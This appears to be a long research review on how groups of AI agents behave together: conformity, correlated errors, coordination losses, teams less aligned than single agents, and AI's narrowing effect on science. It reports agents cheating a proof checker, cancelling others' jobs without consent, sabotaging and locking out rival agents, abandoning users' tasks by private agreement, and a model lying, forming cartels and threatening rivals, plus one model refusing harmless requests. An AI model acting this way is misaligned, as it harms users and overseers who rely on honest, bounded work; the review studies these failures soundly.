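The agents in these studies answered separately. When agents interact, their answers can become even more similar, including on questions where they had no initial preference.

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; later published in *Science Advances*) describes an experiment in which groups of 24 agents played a naming game. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. They gained points if their letters matched and lost points otherwise. Each agent had a record of only its last five interactions and was not told that it belonged to a group. In three of the four models tested, the whole group had settled on one letter by about the fifteenth round. Groups of 200 also reached agreement.

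The groups favoured some letters even when single agents did not. In a version with only two letters, agents chose about equally between them on their first turn, yet the groups settled on M more often. Agents that had failed to match with M and then with Q went back to M 85% of the time, while those that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45% of the time. Over many interactions, this difference pushed the groups towards M.

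Baronchelli, one of the researchers, concludes in *Who governs the swarm?* (2026) that someone could inspect every agent and still miss the preference that governs the group. This is true if the inspector looks only at first choices. The inspector could find the imbalance between M and Q by giving a single agent many invented histories, but the number of possible histories grows so quickly with the number of options that this search becomes impractical even with ten letters.

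*1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes a 2026 *Science Advances* study in which Giordano De Marzo and colleagues tested groups of up to 1,000 agents. They gave each agent one of two meaningless options, then showed one agent at a time what all the others had chosen and asked it to choose again. The agents had no memory and no reward for agreeing, but most models tended to adopt the more popular option. A small initial lead could therefore grow until every agent had made the same choice.

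The strength of this pull towards the majority determined how large a group could get before agreement became very unlikely. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still reached agreement at 1,000, the largest size tested. A vote of 1,000 to 0 in such a group may reflect only which option happened to be slightly ahead at the start.

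These are old models, and following the majority was harmless because neither option was better. The experiment does not show that agents would give up a correct answer they had good reason to believe.

### Nine agents and two servers

Agents can also do badly as a group when each of them has correct information. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), nine agents each have one job to finish and one last chance to send it to a server. Server A can process six jobs and server B can process two. A had been out of service, and the official status report still lists it as down, but all nine agents receive a record showing that A has just completed a job. If *m* agents choose A and *b* choose B, the number of completed jobs is

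min(*m*, 6) + min(*b*, 2)

| Agents choosing A | Agents choosing B | Jobs completed |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 6 |
| 7 | 2 | 8 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 0 | 9 | 2 |

If all nine agents choose A, each has a six-in-nine chance of success, but any one of them would be certain to succeed by switching to B. However, the agents have the same instructions and cannot see one another's choices, so the best they can do is to each choose A independently with a probability of 74%, which would complete 7.4 jobs on average.

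None of the five models reached that level. In 24 trials per model, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 sent nearly every job to A and completed about six. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite sent about two-thirds of its jobs to the smaller server and completed 4.9. Telling Luna and Haiku that nine agents were competing did not solve the problem.

The researchers then gave each agent a different random number, without saying what it was for. Sol's average rose from 6.0 to 7.4 jobs and Gemini's from 4.9 to 7.4. Sol agents with high numbers tended to choose B. Luna and Haiku agents still chose A almost unanimously, and Opus refused a third of the requests that contained a number.

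A further test showed that agents in the same group needed different numbers for the group to work well. When all nine agents had the same number, Sol completed 5.1 jobs and Gemini 5.5, compared with 7.25 for both when the numbers differed. Yet Sol's agents chose A about equally often in the two conditions (160 and 158 times out of 216), so testing them one at a time would have shown almost no sign of the difference in group performance.

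Unanimity is not always wasteful. When Ezaki and colleagues reduced the number of waiting jobs to six, all six could go to A without loss.

### Which remedies work

Buying models from different companies does less to make their judgements independent than one might expect. The three most similar pairs in Kohli's panel each combined models from different companies, and the closest pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Keeping only the best model from each family reduced the panel's effective size from 2.2 to 1.9.

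Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why lower correlation may bring little benefit. If two models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the share of false claims that both accept is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

Gorbett and colleagues used detectors that read models' internal activity and found that errors had an average correlation of 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. If each model accepted 20% of false claims, both would accept 9.8% at the first correlation and 8.2% at the second, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. The actual share that both accepted fell only from 9.8% for same-family pairs to 8.9% for different-family pairs. With another type of detector, the share was slightly higher for different-family pairs.

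Choosing models by their measured mistakes works better than choosing them by brand. Li and colleagues started with panels of the most accurate models and replaced at most two models that duplicated the others' errors. The new panels were slightly more accurate, by at most 1.1 percentage points, and their errors were 25% to 56% more diverse by one measure.

Private inputs can do more, but only if they suit the task. Agents can use private random numbers to spread jobs between servers, because the numbers lead them to make different choices. But a random number carries no information about whether a loan applicant will repay or a drug is safe. For questions like those, each agent needs its own evidence, such as a separate experiment or records that only it can see.

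Törnberg's proposal to record each reviewer's judgement before it sees the others' would prevent the kind of majority-following that De Marzo and colleagues observed, but it can't remove similarities that come from training. Kohli's nine models answered separately and were still only about as useful as two independent judges. Asking them to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors to 0.46. More sophisticated ways of combining their votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation, apart from one unstable method that improved results on one test and worsened them on another.

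### What to measure in real use

Nearly all of this evidence comes from benchmarks and simulations. A more decisive study would take a random sample of real cases, record what each agent concluded before it saw the others' answers, and wait for the outcome. A lender could see which borrowers repaid, and a benefits office could have experts review a sample of decisions. The researchers would then calculate the average correlation between the agents' errors and how often all the agents were wrong on the same case. They would also need the same figures for the people who used to make these decisions, because professionals with the same training share mistakes too. If the agents' errors overlapped no more than the professionals', replacing the professionals with agents would not in itself reduce the variety of judgement.

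Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial check for shared errors that works even when nobody will know the right answer for years. They ask two models, for example, whether 61 is larger than 72 and, separately, whether it is smaller. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, so if both models accept both claims, they share an error. The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. In tests on written answers, after correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, it caught between 30% and 78% of shared errors. An organisation could therefore use it to show that models share errors, but not to rule shared errors out.

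Hiring would be a practical place to begin. New York City already requires companies to audit their hiring algorithms, but Kim, Garg and colleagues note that studies comparing several companies' tools are rare. An auditor could send the same applications to several tools and count how many qualified people all of them reject.

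## Whether safe agents make a safe group

In the server experiment, each of the nine agents made a defensible choice, but the group still left jobs unfinished. That was only inefficient, but individually safe agents might form an unsafe group in the same way. Suppose a developer tests a model alone and finds that it behaves acceptably. Will the group also behave acceptably if a customer runs nine copies of the model as a team, or if the model meets other companies' agents in a market?

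A group is collectively aligned if what its agents do together stays within the goals and limits people have set. Törnberg separates this from collective capability, which is how much the group can accomplish. A group could become more capable and less aligned at the same time. To find out whether this happens, researchers compare one agent doing a whole job with several agents sharing it, keeping the model and everything else the same.

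### Faithful agents and worse results

Agents that serve their principals perfectly can leave all of them worse off, as with the fishing companies' agents. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) gives the example of two self-driving cars that can each take the motorway or the beachfront road. The motorway is worth 6 to each passenger and the beachfront 2. If both cars take the same road, congestion reduces that value by 3 on the motorway or by 2 on the beachfront. Assume that each car's objective exactly matches its passenger's preferences. The first number in each cell is the first passenger's result.

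| | Car 2 takes the motorway | Car 2 takes the beachfront |
|---|---|---|
| **Car 1 takes the motorway** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| **Car 1 takes the beachfront** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

Each passenger is better off on the motorway whatever the other car does, so two cars that each serve their own passenger both take it every day, and each passenger gets 3. If the cars took turns, each passenger would get 6 one day and 2 the next, an average of 4. Sourbut and colleagues prove that in other games the loss can be arbitrarily large, even when every agent shares its principal's preferences and pursues them without error.

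They use "collective alignment" more narrowly, for agents that all have the same preferences. The cars wouldn't need that, because they could have different preferences and still follow a rule about taking turns.

### One agent for each user

Experiments with current models find losses of this kind. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, ran 77 scenarios in which several people wanted different things from one shared resource. In one arrangement, a single coordinator served everyone. In the other, each person had their own agent, and the agents could send one another messages. The study used five models from the Claude, GPT and Qwen families, though not all of them in every setting. Claude Opus 5 gave these results:

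| Shared resource | Measure | Team | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' overnight budget for AI use | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 30% | 64% |
| Queue for adding code before a deadline | Value of code added, as a share of the best possible | 81% | 92% |
| Calendar of a fully booked clinic | Urgent patients seen in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 70.5% | 84.3% |

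In a fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, and one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the team did.

The causes differed between settings. In one of the budget scenarios, four researchers' jobs needed 288 million tokens and the budget was 100 million, so an agent had to decide which jobs to drop, but often none did. As teams grew from four agents to 16, the share of agents that took any action fell from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 66% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 5. Paliskara and colleagues then gave the Claude teams a leader with no jobs of its own and told it to put the most valuable work first. With this leader, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator.

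Groups of agents could also score well while behaving in ways that users would object to. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it.

At the clinic, fitting in an urgent patient meant moving someone with a routine appointment. Opus 5's agents often avoided this by booking the urgent patient for a later day. Missing information was usually not the reason, since even when the facts about a patient's urgency arrived over several calls, some agent had all of them by the end in 80% of the cases that Opus 5 missed. Three instructions raised the team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%: offer urgent patients only same-day appointments, act on information about a patient even if it came from another caller, and complete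 the booking before ending the call. This shows that much of the failure came from agents not knowing what the clinic wanted them to put first. It doesn't show that teams are better than coordinators, because the coordinator achieved its 84.3% without these instructions.

Someone had nearly always sent the special request to the personal assistant that placed the order, but that assistant had seen it before ordering only 47% to 67% of the time. Letting only a leader place orders hardly helped. When Paliskara and colleagues reran Opus 5's failed attempts, 47% succeeded with a leader and 46% with no change. A software check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages raised the success rate to 73%.

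The researchers designed these scenarios to make requests compete, so the gap would presumably be smaller where people's requests rarely conflict. The coordinator is also not always a realistic alternative, because four rival companies would not share one agent as four colleagues might.

### Teams with one owner

Teams of agents may be less aligned than single agents even when one company owns the whole team and the agents have no rival principals. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared teams with single agents on two software projects and ten consulting briefs. They based the briefs on cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies. In one brief, the task was to work out how a regional bank could increase its profits, a goal that Countrywide Financial had pursued through discriminatory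 lending.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams' proposals served the client's business better than single agents' proposals did, but followed the ethical principles in Anthropic's published constitution for its models less closely. Single agents scored 2.9 points higher on a seven-point scale for those principles. This was partly because they refused more often, but a gap of 2.3 points remained after Shen and colleagues removed the refusals. Human raters who didn't know where a proposal came from also found the teams' proposals less ethical.

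The transcripts suggest how this happened. A single agent saw the whole brief and always considered its ethics. In a team, an agent assigned to produce financial projections did so without considering the ethics. Some agents with broader roles raised concerns by email, but their colleagues ignored the emails and then stopped writing to those agents. On the software projects, agents reviewing each other's work tended only to run the existing tests and approve it.

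In a follow-up study, *Aligning AI Teams*, some of the same researchers looked for the cause (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026). They had a project manager and eight programmers, all agents, build a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The brief required the program to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget was enough to treat only 14.

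With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the teams' programs caught far fewer cases than a single agent's, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two less capable models. On a second project, a news recommender that could gain views by promoting misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on a different job.

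Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the psychological term for people's tendency to do less about an emergency when others are present. Agents in the sepsis teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix it if they did notice. When the researchers controlled for these three behaviours, the single agent's average advantage over the team fell from 24 points to 4. This may overstate the link, because the AI model that looked for the behaviours in the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, although it had to quote evidence. On the news recommender, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

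Several obvious remedies were unreliable. Peer review usually didn't close the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis project but not on the recommender. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote down the safety requirements before dividing up the work, and one programmer became safety lead, with the authority to change any file. Having a lead made it more likely that someone would test and repair the program. The written requirements had little effect on testing but seem to have made the programmers more cautious. Even together, the two measures left Opus 4.6 teams 8 points behind a single agent on the recommender.

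All of these comparisons treat the single agent's choice as the right one. That is easy to accept when the alternative is sending people home with a fatal infection, but it would be harder in a milder conflict between cost and quality, where a team that spends less might be doing what its owner prefers.

In these teams, a reviewer that saw only one part of the work was a weak check on the other agents. An agent that was responsible for all of the work and could change it was a much better safeguard, but this arrangement makes the team depend heavily on one agent's judgement.

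### When agents object

*DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which many agents noticed wrongdoing but none had the authority to stop it. The company gave 100 Gemini agents 71 mathematical conjectures to prove in Lean. The agents could post on a bulletin board, message one another and study a shared library of accepted proofs. Their instructions forbade cheating and warned that cheating would earn no credit.

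In the first hour or so, the agents solved 37 of the problems honestly. Then one agent found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs. Because every accepted proof went into the library automatically, the others could see what it had done, and within 27 minutes the agents had passed off every remaining problem as solved.

Only 14% of the agents cheated, while about a quarter objected by auditing proofs, boycotting the false ones and filing complaints. *DeepMind teste 100 agents IA dans une simulation* (2026), from the French news site Le Fil IA, attributes the objectors' failure to their having no way to enforce the rules. Constantin likewise notes that only the checking program enforced the ban on cheating, and that program had failed. One dishonest agent could close a problem for everybody, and complaints could not reopen it.

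DeepMind had meant to study collaboration, not cheating, and this was one run with one model, so the percentages could be quite different in another run. But the experiment shows that a group can produce a fraudulent result even when most of its members have done nothing wrong. It also shows that members' willingness to speak up does little good unless someone is required to consider their objections.

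Le Fil IA also describes agents that joined in cheating once it had become common. Many of OpenAI's test agents had likewise joined in when the group went beyond its assigned tasks in July 2026. Conformity can also change what a group does in less dramatic settings. De Marzo's experiment gave agents meaningless options, so they had no preference to abandon. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) applied the same procedure to disputed questions. In one test, groups of 50 identical agents that began evenly divided always moved towards the same side, which showed that the groups had a preference. With a different starting balance, conformity can override that preference and carry a group to the other side.

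### Does alignment carry over?

Gerrit Großmann, a researcher at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, thinks these failures reveal a mistake in how people understand AI safety. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) objects to treating alignment as a problem that developers could solve once, after which AI would be safe.

He argues that AI systems have no fixed standard to meet, because people disagree about values and change their minds, and AI may itself change what they want. Even with a fixed standard, he says, no general method could prove that a capable system will meet it in every situation. Some versions of this problem are undecidable for sufficiently powerful systems, meaning that no procedure can solve them correctly in every case. Monitoring and training also leave gaps, and small gaps matter at scale. A model that goes wrong in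 one conversation in a million will go wrong about 1,000 times in a billion.

Finally, Großmann argues that aligning each agent would not be enough, because "alignment does not compose". On this argument, a safety guarantee for each agent would not carry over to the group, and a guarantee for the group would not carry over to its dealings with people, companies and governments. Developers and institutions would therefore have to check for safety again at each level, and keep checking as conditions changed.

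The point about composition is the most convincing. Großmann concedes that none of the experiments he cites, including the one by Shen and colleagues, shows that the agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. A critic could therefore say that the teams only exposed faults already in the model. That objection doesn't apply to the example of the two cars, where the passengers lose even though the agents are assumed to be perfect.

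Großmann's case that alignment can't be solved is weaker than his paper's title suggests. Proofs about the worst case rule out a guarantee that covers every system and situation, but they don't show that a particular team will fail often enough to matter. Engineers certify aircraft without proving that no aircraft will ever crash. Großmann accepts that narrow problems can have solutions and that approximate alignment is good enough for many uses. But he argues that AI failures can spread through copying and interaction, so a low failure rate is less reassuring than it would be for separate machines. How reassuring it is depends on how closely connected and how similar the systems are, and both can be measured.

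### What better training and clear roles can do

A more optimistic explanation is that today's teams fail because developers have trained models mainly to work alone and owners organise the teams badly. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicts that developers will stop relying on clever prompts to coordinate agents and will train them directly for teamwork.

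There is evidence that newer models can do better. When Shen and colleagues replaced Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5, the ethical gap between teams and single agents, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consulting tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis project. It did not shrink in the news recommender. The later models Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview also all had large gaps on the sepsis project in the follow-up study, although that study organised its teams differently.

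Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test of how agents handle a conflict. Three copies of a model shared a server, and each had instructions to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. They soon began to sabotage one another's work. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most of the 120 runs ended when one agent locked the others out, or didn't end at all. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though in some of them an agent had used force first.

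A truce between agents is not always what their users want. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which version ran fastest, and the losers gave up the task their users had set. No user had agreed to this. One agent also planned to propose measures that looked neutral but would favour its own version. The contest was much better for the server's owner than sabotage, but two of the three users might have preferred their agents to stop and ask.

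Newer models also seem better at pooling what they know. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all the agents shared favoured the worse option, and the decisive facts were private. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Anthropic still concludes that neither greater intelligence nor the alignment of individual agents is enough to produce good coordination.

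Training for teamwork has risks of its own. Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that agents trained to cooperate may defer too readily to a group that is doing something wrong, while agents trained to compete may become exploitative. In a simulated business contest, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals. Anthropic traced this partly to training meant to help the model resist hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when the company left that training and some business training out of a later model. The case supports the optimists' claim that training can change how groups behave, but also shows that a fix for one group problem can cause another.

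Clear roles have worked better so far, at least where somebody can assign them. A company with its own team of agents can appoint a safety lead, write down its priorities and test the whole team before using it. Nobody has that authority over agents with different owners, so the rules would have to come from the platform or market where the agents interact. The check that made assistants read their messages before ordering is a small example, and it worked without putting any agent in charge.

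Few developers publish tests of groups of agents. Anderson found only two examples in the system cards that accompany new models: some basic tests for Opus 5, and the business contest. Outside researchers can't easily do this testing themselves, because running 74 of the *Worse Together* scenarios once with Opus 5 teams uses about 3.4 billion tokens.

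## Effects on scientific research

Scientists have long relied on checking one another's work, and AI agents now take part in both the work and the checking. Few people doubt that AI helps individual scientists get more done, but people disagree about its effect on science as a whole. If AI draws many scientists towards the same questions, or produces results faster than anyone can check them, the scientists in a field could collectively learn less than they would have without AI, even though each of them is more productive.

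*AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) predicts that AI will widen the range of ideas scientists explore. Human intuition leads researchers to a few promising theories of gravity, for example, and leaves most of the possible ones unexplored, while AI agents can test far more of them against data. But the paper also warns that research methods will become more alike if many groups consult the same models. Both effects could occur, and whether research becomes more or less diverse overall would depend on which is larger.

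### Proofs, swarms and saved hours

The clearest gains are in mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that certain points where a function equals zero all lie on one line. By 2020 mathematicians had proved this for about 42% of the points. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira's *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), an unreleased version of Claude raised the figure to more than 66% in August 2026, after an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked it to try the problem. Human mathematicians then condensed the argument, and a version in Lean let a computer check every step. A second proof later reached the same figure by a different method.

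In September, about ten thousand OpenAI agents worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. They proved that the equations can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid.

Those projects used models that the public could not buy. Gusev and Bernal Neira tested what large groups, or swarms, of ordinary coding agents could do. They gave each swarm a description of a topic or field, access to papers and computing tools, and an instruction to make useful progress and not stop, but no scientific ideas. A fresh agent reviewed each result. Within weeks, the swarms had written research notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science.

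Gusev and Bernal Neira have found no major scientific error in the part of the agents' output they have checked, but they estimate that a full review would take them months. Until that is done, nobody can say how much of the output is both correct and new. The experiment is better evidence that agents can produce plausible theoretical research than that they can replace researchers.

In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, which they mostly spent on more research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Among those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output.

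The hours are the scientists' own estimates, and several of the researchers work for Google, which sells AI. The backlog is more informative because it suggests that ideas are arriving faster than laboratories can test them. That isn't necessarily a loss, since a scientist who can tell which ideas to test first is better off with 50 untested ideas than with ten.

### What 41 million papers show

The largest study of narrowing, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), examined 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It excluded computer science and mathematics, where many papers develop AI methods instead of using them. James Evans, one of the four researchers, also expects societies of agents to make better decisions,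 so AI's critics aren't the only people worried about narrowing.

To find the papers that used AI, the researchers trained a small language model to recognise them from titles and abstracts. They trained it first on papers from eight AI journals and conferences, then on a larger set of publications that the first version had classified as mostly about AI. On a test set of 1,320 papers, each labelled independently by three experts, the model scored 0.875, where 1 would mean that it found every AI paper and flagged no others. It identified 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75% of the total.

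Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it took an average of 7.3 years to lead a project, compared with 8.7 for the others. But AI projects had fewer junior members, with an average of 2.0 instead of 2.9. AI may therefore speed up some scientists' careers while leaving fewer openings for new scientists.

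To measure breadth, Hao and colleagues used another program to turn each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers from the same field, and repeated this 1,000 times. For each batch they calculated the "knowledge extent", which is the distance from the batch's centre to its most distant paper:

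max ‖*p*ᵢ − *c*‖

Here *p*ᵢ is the position of paper *i*, and *c* is the average position of the batch. The median extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers. Their extent was smaller in all six fields and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. A single unusual paper can change this measure, but a second measure, based on how evenly papers spread across topics, showed the same pattern.

The researchers also measured "follow-on engagement", which is the share of pairs of papers citing the same study in which one paper cites the other. Ten papers citing the same study form 45 pairs, so nine citations among them give an engagement of 20%. Engagement was 22% lower around AI papers. Scientists who built on the same AI paper tended to cite one another less, which makes it easier to duplicate work without noticing.

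Hao and colleagues found that the availability of data mattered much more to whether scientists used AI on a topic than the topic's popularity or funding, which hardly mattered. Questions about the origins of natural phenomena, for which data are scarce, could therefore receive less attention.

The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect. Ambitious or well-funded scientists may have taken up AI sooner. The career advantages remained when the researchers compared people with similar early careers, but an early publication record is only a partial measure of a scientist's prospects.

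A bigger problem with the narrowing result is that it compares AI papers with other papers, rather than science after AI with what science would have been without it. If the AI papers were additional to the work scientists would have done anyway, science as a whole could have covered as wide a range of topics as before. AI papers also mention similar techniques in their abstracts, which might place them closer together even when their subjects differ.

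Most of the data also predate chatbots. The study's AI methods include decades-old statistical techniques, and its results for 2023 onward are preliminary. AI use is growing quickly. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) reports that AI-related publications in the natural sciences rose by more than a quarter between 2024 and 2025, to about 80,000.

The AI tool AlphaFold has clearly shifted basic research toward proteins whose structures were previously unknown. In July 2021, it gave biologists predicted structures for hundreds of thousands of proteins. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on proteins with no known structure before then grew by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins with known structures. Early-stage drug development has not yet seen a similar increase.

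These findings are consistent with each other if scientists choose subjects that have data available. A tool that analyses existing data draws them to subjects that already have plenty, while AlphaFold supplied something close to data for proteins that had none.

### Do AI systems propose the same hypotheses?

Chatbots could narrow research more directly, because scientists now ask them what to study. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academics using ChatGPT. Academics exploring a new direction often asked it what to investigate, while those developing a specific question usually brought their own idea and asked for help refining it. If chatbots gave many scientists similar suggestions, the harm would therefore be greatest at the start of a project.

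*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, May 2026) tested for this in an experiment called the "hypothesis hivemind". The experiment used 12 models from four companies and 102 papers, 50 on materials science and 52 on biology. In one task, the models read a summary of a paper's experiments and had to work out the hypothesis behind them. In the other, they read the whole paper and proposed new hypotheses to extend it. Each model answered ten times per paper.

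Agreement is desirable on the first task because it has a definite answer. The second task is open-ended, but the proposals were still very similar. For the materials papers, proposals from different companies' models had an average similarity of 0.64, compared with 0.72 for repeated proposals from one model. The corresponding figures for biology were 0.69 and 0.76.

The researchers also estimated how many distinct ideas the proposals contained. In materials science, ten hypotheses from one model amounted to 2.9 distinct ideas, while one hypothesis from each of ten models amounted to 3.6. In biology, the figures were 2.6 and 3.1. By this measure, a laboratory that consults several companies' models gains less than one extra idea per paper.

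Bisht and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences pushes models towards familiar answers. Their experiment is consistent with that explanation but doesn't establish it, because they didn't compare the same models before and after such training. They also didn't compare the models with people, and ten materials scientists who read the same paper might also propose only four distinct extensions.

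Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, compared research ideas generated by AI with human papers. They gave AI research systems sets of five related papers, told the systems to be original and collected 219,655 ideas in 12 fields. The ideas were 7.5% less broad than human papers on the same subjects, with mathematics the only exception. They were also closer to the five starting papers than later human work was, with an average distance of 0.322 compared with 0.410.

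The gap in breadth is modest, and four of the five models were fairly small. The comparison of distances also favours people somewhat, because the human papers only had to cite one of the five source papers, and scientists often cite work in passing while writing about something else. An AI system that had just read five papers on pancreatic cancer had less reason to move away from that topic.

### When a field settles too early

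Variety can also disappear after research begins. The philosopher Kevin Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) shows how this can happen, using a model in which researchers choose between two methods and learn from one another's results.

Suppose doctors know that an old treatment works for 50% of patients. A new one works for 60%, but the doctors know only that its success rate is either 60% or 40%. In each round, every doctor gives ten patients whichever treatment currently seems better, then revises their opinion using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with.

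Ana and Ben both start 60% confident that a new treatment is better than the old one. Four of Ana's ten patients recover on it, and five of Ben's ten. Five recoveries are equally likely whether the new treatment is better or worse, so Ben's own result leaves him at 60%. Four recoveries are 2.25 times as likely if it is worse, so Ana's confidence falls to 40% and she returns to the old treatment. If Ben sees her results, he also falls to 40% and switches. Neither then learns anything more about the new treatment, because neither is using it. If Ben doesn't see Ana's results, he continues, and his later patients will probably show that the new treatment is better.

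In Zollman's simulations, groups in which everyone saw every result agreed faster but settled on the worse method more often than groups in which each researcher saw only two neighbours' results. When researchers saw fewer results, some kept testing the unpopular method long enough to find out whether it worked.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, found that the result largely disappears unless the problem is hard, with few researchers, small studies and methods that are almost equally good. In the example, a doctor who treats ten patients has a 17% chance of seeing four or fewer recover. With 100 patients, the chance of results poor enough to change Ana's mind is under 2%. With studies that large, sharing everything is quick and safe. It is also safe if somebody keeps testing the unpopular method whatever the early results.

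Even thousands of agents running large experiments may still be at risk if they are copies of one model, because they may all start with the same opinion, unlike Zollman's researchers. If every agent begins 40% confident in the new method, none of them will try it, and restricting their communication won't help. This is the same problem as correlated errors among AI judges, except that it affects research before there are any results to judge.

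Single agents can also settle on an approach too soon. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes agents that were told to explore for 48 hours before writing a paper, unless another agent judged that they had explored enough. They still committed to unpromising approaches too quickly.

*A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes a "Research City" of about 10,000 agents, designed to discourage early agreement. Some agents propose risky work, others extend promising results, and sceptics try to refute the others' findings. The sceptics never exchange messages with the agents whose work they check. Results circulate at occasional conferences, so that agents try different approaches before everyone sees which is ahead. A human "mayor" sets budgets and broad questions, and the agents compete for grants.

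One lab in the city reported a way to train language models to the same quality with about 30% less computing power. Other labs tested related claims without exchanging messages, and they don't all agree. A healthy field might look like this, but Asaria and colleagues have not yet compared the city with an unorganised swarm on the same budget, so the disagreement may not be due to how the city is organised.

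### Reviewing the flood

Peer review is based on the assumptions that authors have checked their work and that papers take a while to write. AI weakens both assumptions. Jimenez and colleagues say that journals are struggling with a rapid influx of AI-generated manuscripts, and that invented citations have led the preprint site arXiv to announce sanctions. Even in Research City, one small call for proposals drew almost a hundred submissions, because agents could write each additional proposal with very little effort.

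Reviewers often lack the information they need to check research done by automated systems. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) examined 24 such systems. Developers had released the code for 83% of them, but had released the random seeds or activity logs needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. (A seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices.) Without the seeds or logs, a reviewer can't easily tell whether a reported success was typical or the best of 50 attempts.

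AI could do some of the reviewing. Agents4Science, a conference held in October 2025, used AI systems as both the main authors and the reviewers, and human experts read the papers that scored well. Early AI reviewers were weak. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025) describes one that often focused on surface problems and missed deeper flaws in method. The technology has since improved, and in October 2026 King and Worthington reported that AI reviews were better than human ones.

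If journals all use the same AI reviewer, sound but unusual papers could become harder to publish, even if the AI rejects fewer of them than a human referee would. Suppose human referees reject such a paper 70% of the time. If five journals use different referees who judge independently, the chance that all five reject it is about 17%. If all five use the same AI model, which wrongly rejects only 40% of such papers but gives the same verdict every time, the chance is 40%. Real human referees aren't fully independent, so the difference would be smaller in practice. Journals could limit the problem by using AI to find errors and leaving people to judge whether an unusual idea deserves consideration.

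### Proofs and experiments

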